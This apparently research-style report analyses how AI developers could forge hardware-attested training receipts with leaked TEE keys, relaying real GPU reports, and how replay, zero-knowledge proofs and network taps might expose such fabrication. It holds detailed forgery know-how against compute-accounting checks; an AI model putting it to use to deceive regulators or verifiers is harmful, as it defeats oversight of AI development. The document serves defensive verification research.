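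A remote verifier takes no part in that exchange. It sees a quote showing that the processor loaded approved software, and infers that the software checked its own GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, calls the processor "the attestation trust anchor". Intel likewise writes that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and that it relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust.

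The verifier can also ask for the GPU's report. Intel's Trust Authority service handles both this report and the TDX quote. Software on the prover's side collects the two separately and sends them together. Intel checks the quote, normally has NVIDIA check the GPU report, and returns one signed token with both results. A request can cover up to eight GPUs. In Intel's sample token, the entry for each GPU lists its model, unique identifier, firmware and driver versions, and certificate status. No field identifies the virtual machine or computer that the GPU is attached to, and Intel's description of the service allows the server with the GPU to be "local or remote".

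The two passing results in a token could therefore come from different machines. With an uncompromised processor this may not matter much, because the approved software has an encrypted session with its GPU and can request the report from that same GPU. If no approved software is running, a verifier can't infer from the token that both results came from the same machine.

### A genuine report from another computer

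Chuang and colleagues showed this with the key they had taken from an Intel processor by watching its memory bus. They tested two applications built on dstack, a Phala Network toolkit that lets developers run packaged programs in TDX virtual machines. One application hosted Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that run code), and the other gave users access to a language model. The team forged a TDX quote and, for the GPU, presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

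The researchers did not need to extract a GPU key or alter a GPU's firmware. The NVIDIA signatures were valid because a real GPU had made them. A nonce does not prevent this attack, since the forger can pass the verifier's nonce to a real GPU elsewhere and return its signed response. The verifier needs evidence that a particular GPU did the work, but the nonce shows only that some GPU signed recently.

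For a training claim, a forger could combine the two kinds of evidence as follows.

| Part of the evidence | Where the forger gets it | Is the content true? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved training software loaded on a genuine processor | Signed with the stolen processor key | No |
| Hashes of the data, settings and final weights | Written into the quote's free field | Whatever the forger chooses |
| Genuine GPU, approved firmware, confidential mode | Signed by a real GPU | Yes |
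| This GPU trained this model | The verifier's own inference | No |

A developer that trained a model on data forbidden by an agreement could forge a quote that names a permitted dataset and the real final weights, then attach a fresh report from one of its own GPUs. That GPU might have been idle throughout the claimed run. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed a proof of training that includes a token from the GPU, and a forger could supply a real token, though this attack lies outside their threat model.

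The forger cannot invent a GPU this way, because every report traces back to the identity key of one real chip, and that chip has to answer the nonce. A verifier that records the chips' identifiers could notice the same GPU in two claims that overlap in time, or a GPU that belongs to someone else. This would hinder a forger who owns few GPUs, but a large AI developer has plenty and can have each one sign an accurate report about itself. The number it would need depends on the size of the claimed run.

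Hardware attestation also doesn't show "where the machine physically is" (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026), so a verifier cannot use the report alone to confirm that a GPU is in the data centre the prover has declared.

### Putting one report inside the other

One remedy is to have the processor sign the GPU's evidence along with its own. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which strangers contribute machines. Each virtual machine puts the GPU's report and details of the machine into the free field of its TDX quote.

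CENSUS linked the TDX and GPU attestations through the network connection because Intel's combined service did not yet work on Google's cloud when CENSUS ran its tests. The virtual machine created a certificate for its web server and put a hash of the certificate in the TDX quote. The client connected only to a server with that certificate and asked it for the GPU's result. The server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client also relied on the server's software to ensure the GPU's report was new.

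Both methods are useful against a dishonest host that has no stolen key. The approved software reports on the GPU it is actually using, and the host cannot replace that report without invalidating the processor's signature. But the binding depends on that signature, so a forger who has the processor's key can put any GPU report or certificate hash in the free field and sign it.

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are aware that two valid reports may not belong together. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 draft by a team from the three companies, proposes a common format for combined results on Microsoft's cloud. It has an optional field for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", which can be true, false or unknown. A cautious verifier would reject a result if the field were missing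 or unknown. Even "true" could be wrong, because the service that fills in the field could be checking a forged quote.

Large training runs also do not fit the draft's assumptions. The draft treats the set of GPUs in a virtual machine as fixed, and assumes that the GPUs do not share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. But training a large model normally requires GPUs to exchange data constantly.

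### TDX Connect, SEV-TIO and newer GPUs

At present a GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory. The driver encrypts the data and copies it to a buffer in unprotected memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO would let an approved device read the protected memory directly.

In the process Gu and colleagues describe, the host assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, and a trusted component on the processor's side authenticates the GPU and checks its firmware measurements. The component passes this evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. Hardware encryption then protects the connection, and the processor lets only accepted devices access the virtual machine's memory. With these protections in place, the host could not easily swap the GPU afterwards.

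This ties the GPU to the virtual machine much more tightly, but it was not yet in general use in the first half of 2026. NVIDIA's release notes for version 590 of its driver, which Gu and colleagues cite, list only the older method for both Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link and device authentication in February 2026. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported that data still passed through encrypted buffers on a TDX server with eight Blackwell GPUs.

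Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves unencrypted to save time. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when training on eight GPUs, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs. They did not test whether the protection can be broken.

None of this prevents forgery once a forger has the processor's key. The virtual machine can identify the GPU it has accepted, but a remote verifier still relies on a quote signed with that key for this information. The forger can sign a quote stating that a properly connected GPU was present, even if there was no virtual machine or connection.

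The GPU would have to sign something about the virtual machine it is connected to. Requiring the GPU's nonce to include a hash of the virtual machine's public key would not be enough, because the GPU signs whatever nonce it receives, and the forger could compute the hash and send it. A stronger design would have the GPU sign a record of its encrypted session with the holder of that key. The forger would then need a real session with a real GPU, but could run it from an ordinary computer with altered software, because the GPU cannot independently distinguish a genuine processor from a computer using that processor's leaked key. This design would make forgery harder but would not show what the GPU computed.

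NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems pair its next-generation Rubin GPUs with its own Vera CPU, and the company advertises confidential computing across the whole rack. A verifier that accepted only evidence rooted in NVIDIA's keys could ignore quotes made with a stolen Intel key. But someone who extracted Vera's key could forge evidence that this verifier would accept, and there seems to be no published test of how well Vera protects its key from the chip's owner.

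### Has anyone extracted a GPU's key?

No one appears to have published the extraction of an attestation key from a data-centre GPU. Gu and colleagues mention none in their review of attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, which includes electromagnetic and cache leaks, failures to isolate users sharing a GPU, and code injection. In their own experiments on an H100, they found that some information about the traffic between processor and GPU was exposed, and that a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop certain commands, but they do not report accessing any attestation key.

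A GPU key may be harder to steal than Intel's. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor inside the GPU can access the identity key. The H100's main memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no memory slot for an interposer like the one used on servers. Opening the package to reach the wiring would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That would strongly deter a thief who has only one GPU, but it would matter less to a developer that owns thousands.

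The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the GPU is secure, because outsiders have had little to examine. NVIDIA keeps most of the GPU's firmware closed. Gu and colleagues found conflicting accounts of which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, and could not determine which was right. When they scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 locations still returned data to the host, and NVIDIA has not explained what they are for. Attackers have also had less reason to attack the GPU while a stolen CPU key and a borrowed GPU report are enough to forge evidence.

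Researchers have already extracted keys from another NVIDIA chip. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, an embedded chip that Tesla used in its driver-assistance system. NVIDIA had left a testing boot loader in the chip and disabled it with fuses before sale. The researchers re-enabled it by disturbing the voltage and ran their own code with the highest privileges. They then copied the boot loader's code and the keys that decrypt later stages of the start-up software.

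The keys extracted from the Tegra X2 decrypt firmware and do not sign attestation reports, so the attack could not have produced a false report from a GPU. The Tegra X2 is also older than the H100 and a different product. On some H100 boards, both the GPU's boot ROM and a separate security chip check the GPU's first firmware, and an attacker might have to defeat both checks. Still, the attack shows that NVIDIA has shipped a chip whose start-up protection failed against someone with physical access, which any prover with its own GPUs also has. It is not publicly known whether the H100 or its successors would resist the same kind of attack.

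## What could the holder of one leaked key make a verifier believe?

A prover with a stolen key might sign a false account of chips that were secretly used for something else, or a false training history that makes a real model appear to comply with the rules. How much one key helps with either depends on how many different keys the verifier expects on a receipt, and on what the verifier can check without trusting the signature.

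### Alibis and false histories

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a developer that claims its data centre uses 80% of its compute to run finished models and 20% to train new ones, when the whole site is working on one large training run. A developer could also present successive parts of one large run as several unrelated smaller ones. Neither trick needs a stolen key if regulators rely on the developer's own accounts. Signed receipts would make both much harder, because the developer would need a receipt for all the work it claims to have done, but a developer with a stolen key could forge those receipts.

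The holder of a leaked key could also forge evidence that chips were doing something other than training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof casing, to keep track of what the chip does. It suggests that this processor could also certify that a chip ran scientific simulations or sat idle. Idleness would be easiest to fake, since an idle chip leaves no weights or outputs to examine, but a site hiding a large run would use far more electricity than idle chips would. The prover therefore needs to claim other work that would use about as much power, and a permitted training run fits well.

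In the second case, the prover wants to use or sell a real model whose training broke a rule. Developers can often get away with this today. Ansari finds that compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, so a developer slightly over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could report a lower number. Signed receipts would close that gap too. Petrie and colleagues think receipts could also support claims about a developer's datasets and training methods, and about whether it ran the required safety tests at regular intervals during training. Somebody with the right key could make all of these claims falsely.

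Physical limits on what a chip can do are a better defence against alibis than against false histories, because they restrict only receipts that overstate compute. An alibi needs such a receipt, while a false history usually needs one that understates compute or names the wrong data.

### Showing what the chips did not do

Compute accounting tries to show that a developer did not train a forbidden model, which no single receipt can show. The verifier works out how much computing the prover's known chips could have done and subtracts the total on the receipts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the data centre's key argument is that too few unverified chip operations, or chip-hours, remain to carry out a violation.

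An imaginary site has 20,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and is under an agreement that forbids undeclared training runs above 10^25 operations. The illustrative figures below cover 90 days.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| The most the site could have done | 1.56 × 10^26 |
| Receipts for one declared training run | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| Receipts for running finished models | 0.50 × 10^26 |
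| Unexplained | 0.06 × 10^26 |

The unexplained part is too small for a forbidden run, so the site passes. If the training run is fabricated, the verifier's arithmetic is correct but uses a false number, and the true unexplained figure is about 1.06 × 10^26, more than ten times the limit.

The protected certificate counts that Baker and colleagues propose reveal missing receipts, so they do not help against a forger who adds false ones. The forger can also sign a false count.

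Real chips never run at their peak speed for long, which complicates the sum. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that does useful work, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and that developers commonly reach about 50% in training. An honest site could therefore never explain all its theoretical operations. One of their solutions is to count chip-hours:

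chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume high utilisation, because a false receipt then accounts for fewer chips. If the verifier assumes 50%, a receipt for 10^26 operations accounts for 90 days' work by about 25,700 chips. At 90%, it accounts for only about 14,300. A high assumption also leaves honest but less efficient developers with chip hours they cannot explain, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving those developers technical help to run their chips more efficiently.

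A prover can also overstate how much compute it used without a stolen key. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code padded with calculations that have no effect and then skip them, or design a model whose outputs it can predict without running it. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest of these to counter. Someone with a stolen key could also sign a receipt for padded code, so that the declared program appears to justify the claimed compute.

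The verifier can get some evidence about what chips did not do without relying on receipts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a group of chips with only slow connections to other chips cannot take part in a larger parallel run, however incomplete the declarations are. A leaked key cannot change those connections, but the verifier has to learn about them from an inspection. If it relies instead on signed reports of how the chips are configured, which Petrie and colleagues suggest for small clusters, the forger can sign those too.

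### Which parts of a receipt the forger controls

A forger with the key can put any value in any field and produce a valid signature. Some values would still conflict with something the forger does not control.

| Part of the receipt | What the holder of one key can write | What might contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Software measurement | The approved value, copied | Nothing in the report |
| Identity of the signing chip | Only the chip the key belongs to | The key's certificate |
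| Firmware version | Depends on which secret leaked | The key's certificate, unless the root seed leaked |
| Start and end times | Any | Nonces the verifier sent during the run |
| Data and settings | Any hash | A request to see data that matches the hash |
| Starting weights | Any hash | A starting point that the verifier chose |
| Final weights | Any hash | The weights and behaviour of the released model |
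| Compute used | Any number | Peak speed of the chips, multiplied by time |
| Other chips in the run | Any list | Those chips' own signatures, if the verifier requires them |

The data hash must match a real dataset, because the verifier may later ask to see the data. But the forger can produce a correct hash of a permitted dataset without training on it. In the GPT-2 test by Chantasantitam and colleagues, this would have avoided nearly all the computing time, most of which went to training rather than hashing.

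The final weights restrict a false history more than an alibi. If the developer releases the model, its hash has to match the receipt, and a model that clearly knows the contents of forbidden data would cast doubt on the list of permitted datasets. An alibi does not require any particular model, so the forger could present an older one as the result, or claim that the run failed and produced nothing worth keeping. A verifier could refuse to accept a claim of failure without intermediate copies of the weights, and could compare the quality of any model presented with the compute claimed for it.

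The times of training steps are hard to fake if the verifier collected evidence as the run was claimed to happen. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record in which each training step includes a signed hash of the previous step, so nobody can alter one step without changing the later ones. But someone who holds the signing key can build the whole chain afterwards. The verifier therefore has to collect parts of the chain during the supposed run, using fresh nonces, so that the forger must commit to the early steps before inventing the later ones.

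The holder of a leaked key could also mislead a verifier about where a chip is. Petrie and colleagues describe a check in which a trusted computer at a known place measures how long a chip takes to answer, which limits how far away the chip can be. The chip uses its key to prove its identity when it answers. Someone with a copy of the key can have an ordinary computer near the trusted one answer instead, while the chip is in another country. Petrie and colleagues say that better protection of the identity key would make the check much more trustworthy.

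The key holder cannot use the key to forge physical measurements of the chip. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows that a sensor on a GPU's power supply can detect training when the operator has declared other work, though the operator can defeat the method by secretly training during the reference recording.

### Who signs for the cluster

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and the designers of a receipt have to decide which machines sign it.

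The simplest design uses one coordinating machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype does this on a small scale, with a single Intel quote covering the whole job and its GPU. Baker and colleagues propose similar cluster certificates, in which the main processor lists the chips. Petrie and Aarne describe products under development at Mithril Security and EQTY Lab in which hardware keys sign the software loaded first and a temporary session key signs the code and data loaded after that. A thief with the processor's hardware key can approve new session keys and falsify any number of jobs, while a thief with only the session key can falsify one.

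This arrangement is cheap and suits the products now on sale, but one leaked key is enough to certify everything.

In the second arrangement, each server signs for itself. A typical training server has eight accelerators, and its main processor attests to their work. The verifier, or software it trusts, collects the receipts from all the servers. Baker and colleagues propose that chips could also check one another, with each chip refusing to work with any that cannot show a certificate signed by the verifier, because a prover might mix a few altered chips into an honest cluster and use them to pass data around without recording it. This check also depends on keys, so an altered machine with a leaked key could join the cluster and pass as an approved one.

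In the third arrangement, each accelerator signs a statement of how many operations it did and for which job. Petrie and Aarne sketch how this could work across a cluster. Suppose accelerators A and B do 5 and 7 units of work, and C uses both results and adds 3 of its own. C's guarantee processor attaches to the result a tally of 5 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, 15 in total. If D then combines C's result with A's, adding the totals would count A's work twice. Because the tally lists each accelerator separately, D's guarantee processor can detect that A's work is already included.

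This protects against a leaked key only if each entry keeps the signature of the accelerator that did the work. If the guarantee processor on C signs the total on behalf of A and B, each accelerator acts as a small coordinator, and someone with C's key can invent all the earlier work. Petrie and colleagues want to combine receipts this way for privacy, so that the verifier learns only that a model took fewer than some number of operations. The final receipt would then depend on the key of the device that combined them. A developer that wants to keep its methods secret and a verifier worried about leaked keys will disagree about how much to combine.

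Messages between accelerators are another weak point. Signing every message would be slow, so in Petrie and Aarne's design each accelerator shares one symmetric key with all the accelerators that receive its data. Anyone with a symmetric key can create messages as well as check them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that somebody who compromised one device could therefore forge transmissions from every device whose key it held. They suggest that each accelerator occasionally use its private key, which it does not share, to sign a summary of what it has sent.

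No accelerator on sale does any of this. NVIDIA's GPUs sign statements about their firmware and configuration, not about the computations they run. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

### The count for a run of 10^26 operations

The following example is illustrative, with round figures. Suppose a prover wants to fabricate a training run of 10^26 operations over 90 days on NVIDIA H100s, and suppose each does about 10^15 operations a second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip can do at most

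10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 operations

and the run needs at least

10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^21) ≈ 13,000 chips

or about 1,600 servers with eight GPUs each. The table shows how many keys the forger needs if the verifier rejects any receipt that exceeds the physical limit.

| Who signs | Most that one key can certify | Share of the run | Keys needed for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 10^26 operations | 100% | 1 |
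| Each server | 6.2 × 10^22 operations | 0.06% | About 1,600 |
| Each accelerator | 7.8 × 10^21 operations | 0.008% | About 13,000 |

The verifier has to apply the limit itself, because the holder of a key can sign any number with it. For a server, the verifier also needs to know how many GPUs the server has, which a quote from the processor does not establish. The forger could relay genuine reports from other GPUs to make up the claimed number.

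The limit also depends on the verifier knowing when the run started and ended. If the verifier sent no nonces during the 90 days, a forger could claim that the run had lasted 900 days on a tenth of the chips, and would then need about 1,300 accelerator keys.

The right limit also depends on the number format. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's speed as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit integers, a low-precision format. If a verifier used this speed as the limit for a run that supposedly used more precise numbers, each key could certify about twice as much computation, and 6,500 keys would be enough. A receipt should therefore include the number format, and the verifier should set the limit to match.

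A limit at peak speed is also too high, since an honest chip training at 50% utilisation would do only half as much. Suppose the verifier limits each receipt to peak speed but assumes 50% utilisation when it converts operations to chip-hours. One stolen accelerator key then certifies 7.8 × 10^21 operations, enough to explain the time of two chips for 90 days. If the verifier uses the same figure in both places, each key explains the time of exactly one chip, so the prover needs a stolen key for every chip whose time it needs to explain. Signing by accelerators probably can't do better than that.

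### What changes the count

A large developer owns enough machines to collect the keys. At the speed reported for TEE.fail, one team could extract keys from all 1,600 servers in about 17 days, plus the time needed to open them. Ten teams would finish much sooner. Requiring a signature from every server increases the work of forgery roughly in proportion to the number of servers, but does not make forgery impossible.

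Nobody has published a way to extract an accelerator's key, so we don't know how long it would take or whether it would ruin the chip. If one team needed a day per chip, it would take about 35 years to extract the keys from 13,000 chips, but a hundred teams could finish in about four months. If extraction ruined the chips, the prover would lose about $390 million of H100s at the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use. The ruined chips also could not do the secret work that the alibi was meant to hide, so the prover would gain only if it had other chips that the verifier did not know about.

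Inspectors are also more likely to catch a prover who has to extract many keys. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident casing is good enough for verification, because nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. Suppose a prover has 100,000 accelerators and has tampered with 13,000. An inspector who examines 50 at random has about one chance in a thousand of missing them all. If the prover needed just one server's key, and the accelerators were in 12,500 servers, inspecting 50 servers at random would find the tampered one only 0.4% of the time. Inspectors benefit from a larger number of extractions only if extraction leaves marks. The software attacks on SGX left none on the chip, and a bus interposer probably leaves none either.

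How long stolen keys stay useful also depends on which secret leaked. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might need new firmware about every three months. If each update produced a new key, as on AMD's and Intel's processors, a forger who had copied only the old keys would have to go back to every machine. A forger with the root seeds could compute the new keys without returning. Either way, the forger needs a separate secret for each chip. A secret that many chips share would reduce that number to one, as Intel's anonymous group keys did. A leak of the chip maker's own records would do the same if they were sufficient to recreate its chips' keys.

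A weak link between the processor and the accelerator can have the same effect even when no accelerator's key has leaked. Suppose each accelerator signs the number of operations it performs, but the server's processor or a coordinator supplies the name of the job. The prover runs its forbidden training on all 13,000 chips. Each count is genuine and within the physical limit, and the total is correct, so the prover only has to attach a false description of the software and data. If a coordinator signs that description, one leaked processor key is enough. To prevent this, each accelerator would have to sign hashes of the code and data it processed. The guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne propose could do that, since all data entering and leaving the accelerator would pass through them.

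Physical limits do little to prevent false histories. Suppose the prover has already trained a model with 10^26 operations and wants to report fewer than 10^25. It could present the finished weights as the random starting weights of a new run of 9 × 10^24 operations, on about 1,200 chips that all sign honestly. Only the first receipt, which describes the starting weights, has to be false. A model this large would be spread across several accelerators, so the forger might need a handful of keys, or just one if a single machine loads the weights and distributes them. Petrie and Aarne call the general problem FLOP laundering and suggest that developers explain to auditors where outside data came from. For the starting weights, the verifier could supply the random numbers used to generate them.

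If the original training took place on chips and dates covered by compute accounting, 10^26 operations would still be unexplained. The prover would then also have to forge evidence that those chips were doing other work, which would take even more keys. But if the prover had trained the model before the agreement began, or on chips the verifier did not know about, one false receipt could be enough.

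## What evidence independent of the key would expose a fabricated run?

A verifier needs evidence that the key cannot produce, because examining a well-made forgery more closely will not expose it. The TEE.fail forgery verified as UpToDate, and if a forger also copies approved measurements, the verifier has no difference to find. The verifier can repeat some of the training, ask for a mathematical proof of it, or measure the power and network traffic at the site where it supposedly happened.

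### Repeating part of the run

Training is a long series of small updates. In each one, the software uses the current weights and a batch of data to work out how to reduce the model's errors, then adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone with the same weights, data and settings can repeat an update, which researchers call replay, and should get almost the same result.

1. During training, the prover regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records which data it used between checkpoints and in what order.
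2. The prover sends the verifier a hash of these records, so it cannot change them later.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random, a segment being the training between two checkpoints.
4. For each segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint on its own machines, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

The prover must commit to its checkpoints before the verifier picks which segments to rerun, or it could train only those segments. A forger who did no training would have to supply thousands of checkpoints that each train into the next. Invented checkpoints would fail the first time the verifier reran a segment and compared the result with the next checkpoint, and the obvious way to get checkpoints that pass is to do the training.

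Replaying the training can expose a fabricated run even if every attestation key has leaked, as long as the verifier physically controls the machines that do the replay. If the prover ran those machines and attested to them remotely, a forger could fake the replay's result too. Baker and colleagues therefore expect this kind of check to need separate trusted clusters, which both sides can secure physically.

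### How many segments to check

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and 100 of them, or 1%, are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that 300 checks all miss is about

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

and the verifier finds a false segment with about 95% probability. The checks take 3% of the run's compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is 3 × 10^24 operations, or 90 days' work for about 390 H100s at full speed (nearly 800 at a more realistic 50%).

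| False segments out of 10,000 | Checks for at least a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no training took place) | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 | About 300 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

Sampling is much better at finding large lies than small ones. To cover up a big secret run, a prover has to invent most of the declared work, and a few dozen checks would expose that. But if a prover added ten segments of forbidden data to an otherwise honest run, 300 checks would miss them about three times out of four.

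The measured verification time is close to this estimate. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the verifier checked 50 of 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), which took 6.1% of the training time instead of 5% because the method includes an extra test. The only attack in that experiment with any success was to do part of the training honestly and fake the rest.

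### Honest error and deliberate cheating

Two computers rarely repeat training exactly, because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a forger can try to keep fabricated results within that tolerance.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the basic scheme, which is meant to make forging a proof take at least as much work as training honestly. As *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) explains, the prover hands over the dataset, periodic checkpoints and a list of the data used for each. The verifier retrains a segment and accepts it if the distance between the resulting weights and the prover's is below a threshold the verifier set beforehand.

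Attacks soon followed. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes one in which the forger trains honestly for far fewer steps than it claims. The forger then uses some of the saved compute to craft data that makes a single further step produce the weights it wants.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, in which a verifier replays a segment of training and measures the error relative to how far the weights moved. This helps against a forger who places checkpoints so close together that almost any result would fall within a fixed threshold. Because replay takes a lot of compute, the verifier replays only a few segments and runs lighter checks on all of them, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's errors on held-out data or for segments in which the weights moved an unusual distance.

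The method also relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on data it has just seen. This can show that the prover used the declared data, but not that it used only that data. *Training Witnesses* tested the method and found that it did not reliably detect added data.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures error in gradients, the corrections that the software calculates before it changes the weights, because later steps in an update can shrink the traces of cheating. The researchers measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on ten GPUs, and they treat anything outside that range as cheating. With fixed training settings, this wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results.

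OVIG was tested against five kinds of attack. Four were shortcuts or tampering, such as skipping part of a batch or training at lower precision. In the fifth, the attacker knew the permitted range and stayed inside it while pushing the model towards a chosen behaviour. None succeeded against OVIG, but the fifth defeated proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and a third method in at least one setting each.

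Checking added 14.3% to the compute of unverified training. Storage can be a bigger burden. Each checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 of them would fill about 8 petabytes. Su and colleagues kept checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, which cut the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996, and still no attack succeeded.

OVIG uses no attestation keys, so leaked ones would not affect it. But it was designed for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model, and some of its assumptions do not hold in governance. The customer sets the task, whereas a prover under a treaty would choose its own data and starting point. OVIG also assumes that a majority of the committee that replays the segments is honest. Providers who cheat lose a deposit, which would hardly deter a state that wanted to hide a forbidden run. The committee also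 sees the data and weights it checks, and Su and colleagues offer no privacy during a dispute.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma replay training updates on the trainer's own machine, so the trainer doesn't have to hand over checkpoints. A recording program takes a small fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen so the trainer cannot predict them, and compares the results. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. In tests, the method found nearly all cases where the trainer had substituted enough data to poison a model.

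However, the recording program runs on hardware the prover controls, and Liu and Sharma assume that the prover cannot copy or imitate the program. Their fast version hides its secrets in deliberately obscured code. Leaked chip keys would not break it, but a prover who can extract keys from a processor might well be able to extract secrets from a program. They also describe a version in which the program produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. That version would be slower but would depend much less on secrecy.

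### What replay misses

A successful replay shows that the declared data and settings turn one checkpoint into the next, but not when the prover first did this or on which chips. Suppose a developer trained a permitted model last year and kept every checkpoint. This year it uses its chips for a forbidden run, and uses stolen keys to sign receipts stating that those chips trained last year's model. Every segment the verifier replays will match, because the developer did train that model.

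The verifier can limit this with the same precautions that help against false histories. If it chooses the starting weights, the run can't have begun before that choice. If it collects checkpoint hashes during the run, each checkpoint must have existed by the time its hash was collected. Neither precaution relies on the chips' keys, but the verifier has to arrange both before the run starts.

The location of the declared training is harder to establish. The prover could do that training in a secret data centre while the declared chips worked on the forbidden model. The prover would usually gain little, since it could have used the secret data centre for the forbidden run instead. The swap might make sense if the chips in the secret data centre were rented and the prover did not want the forbidden model on somebody else's machines.

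Replay also confirms useless calculations as readily as useful ones. Baker and colleagues write that researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation produced the stated result without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights and training data. The prover commits to the weights and data, turns the calculation into a very large set of equations, and answers random challenges that it has almost no chance of passing if any equation is false. The verifier checks the answers on its own computer without having to trust the prover's chip or its manufacturer, so the proof would be just as convincing if every attestation key had leaked.

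The main obstacle is the compute needed to produce the proofs. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report figures for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the rest fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one update takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. At that ratio, proving the 300 sampled segments above would take 30 times as much compute as the whole run. The ratio would probably be higher for ordinary training, which changes every weight.

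*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by proving something narrower. The trainer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the training.

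This would expose a forger whose receipt names weights that don't exist or a model far weaker than the claimed compute should have produced, but not a forger who presented a good model from an earlier run.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify the training itself. It argues that the estimated overhead of about 500,000 times reported by Baker and colleagues applies only to methods that translate the whole calculation into equations. In the proposed design, the trainer publishes hashes of the architecture, data and starting weights before the run, and hashes of intermediate results during it. When an auditor challenges a step, the trainer repeats it on ordinary GPUs and proves that a random sample of its values agree with each other and with the published hashes.

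They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly from making the GPUs give exactly the same result every time. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept would take about 36 months. It would cover the initial training of conventional models, but not mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each word), reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres.

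Mathematics alone does not establish when and where a computation ran either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that every hash in such a scheme comes from the trainer, who could produce a consistent set for "phantom computations" that the cluster never performed. They therefore add a network monitor outside the trainer's control.

### Watching the network

A network tap copies the data passing between servers. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor owns the tap, which hashes the messages as they pass. If the GPUs give exactly repeatable results, the weights and data of a training step determine the messages the servers exchange. The auditor can then challenge the trainer to show that the declared step produces the messages the tap recorded. A site that was training a different model would have sent different messages.

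Taps tie the recorded work to a time and place, which replay alone does not do. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes taps as the default way to capture evidence. The verifier would rerun random samples of the recorded work on machines with no outside connection, and could switch to zero-knowledge proofs if that technology matures.

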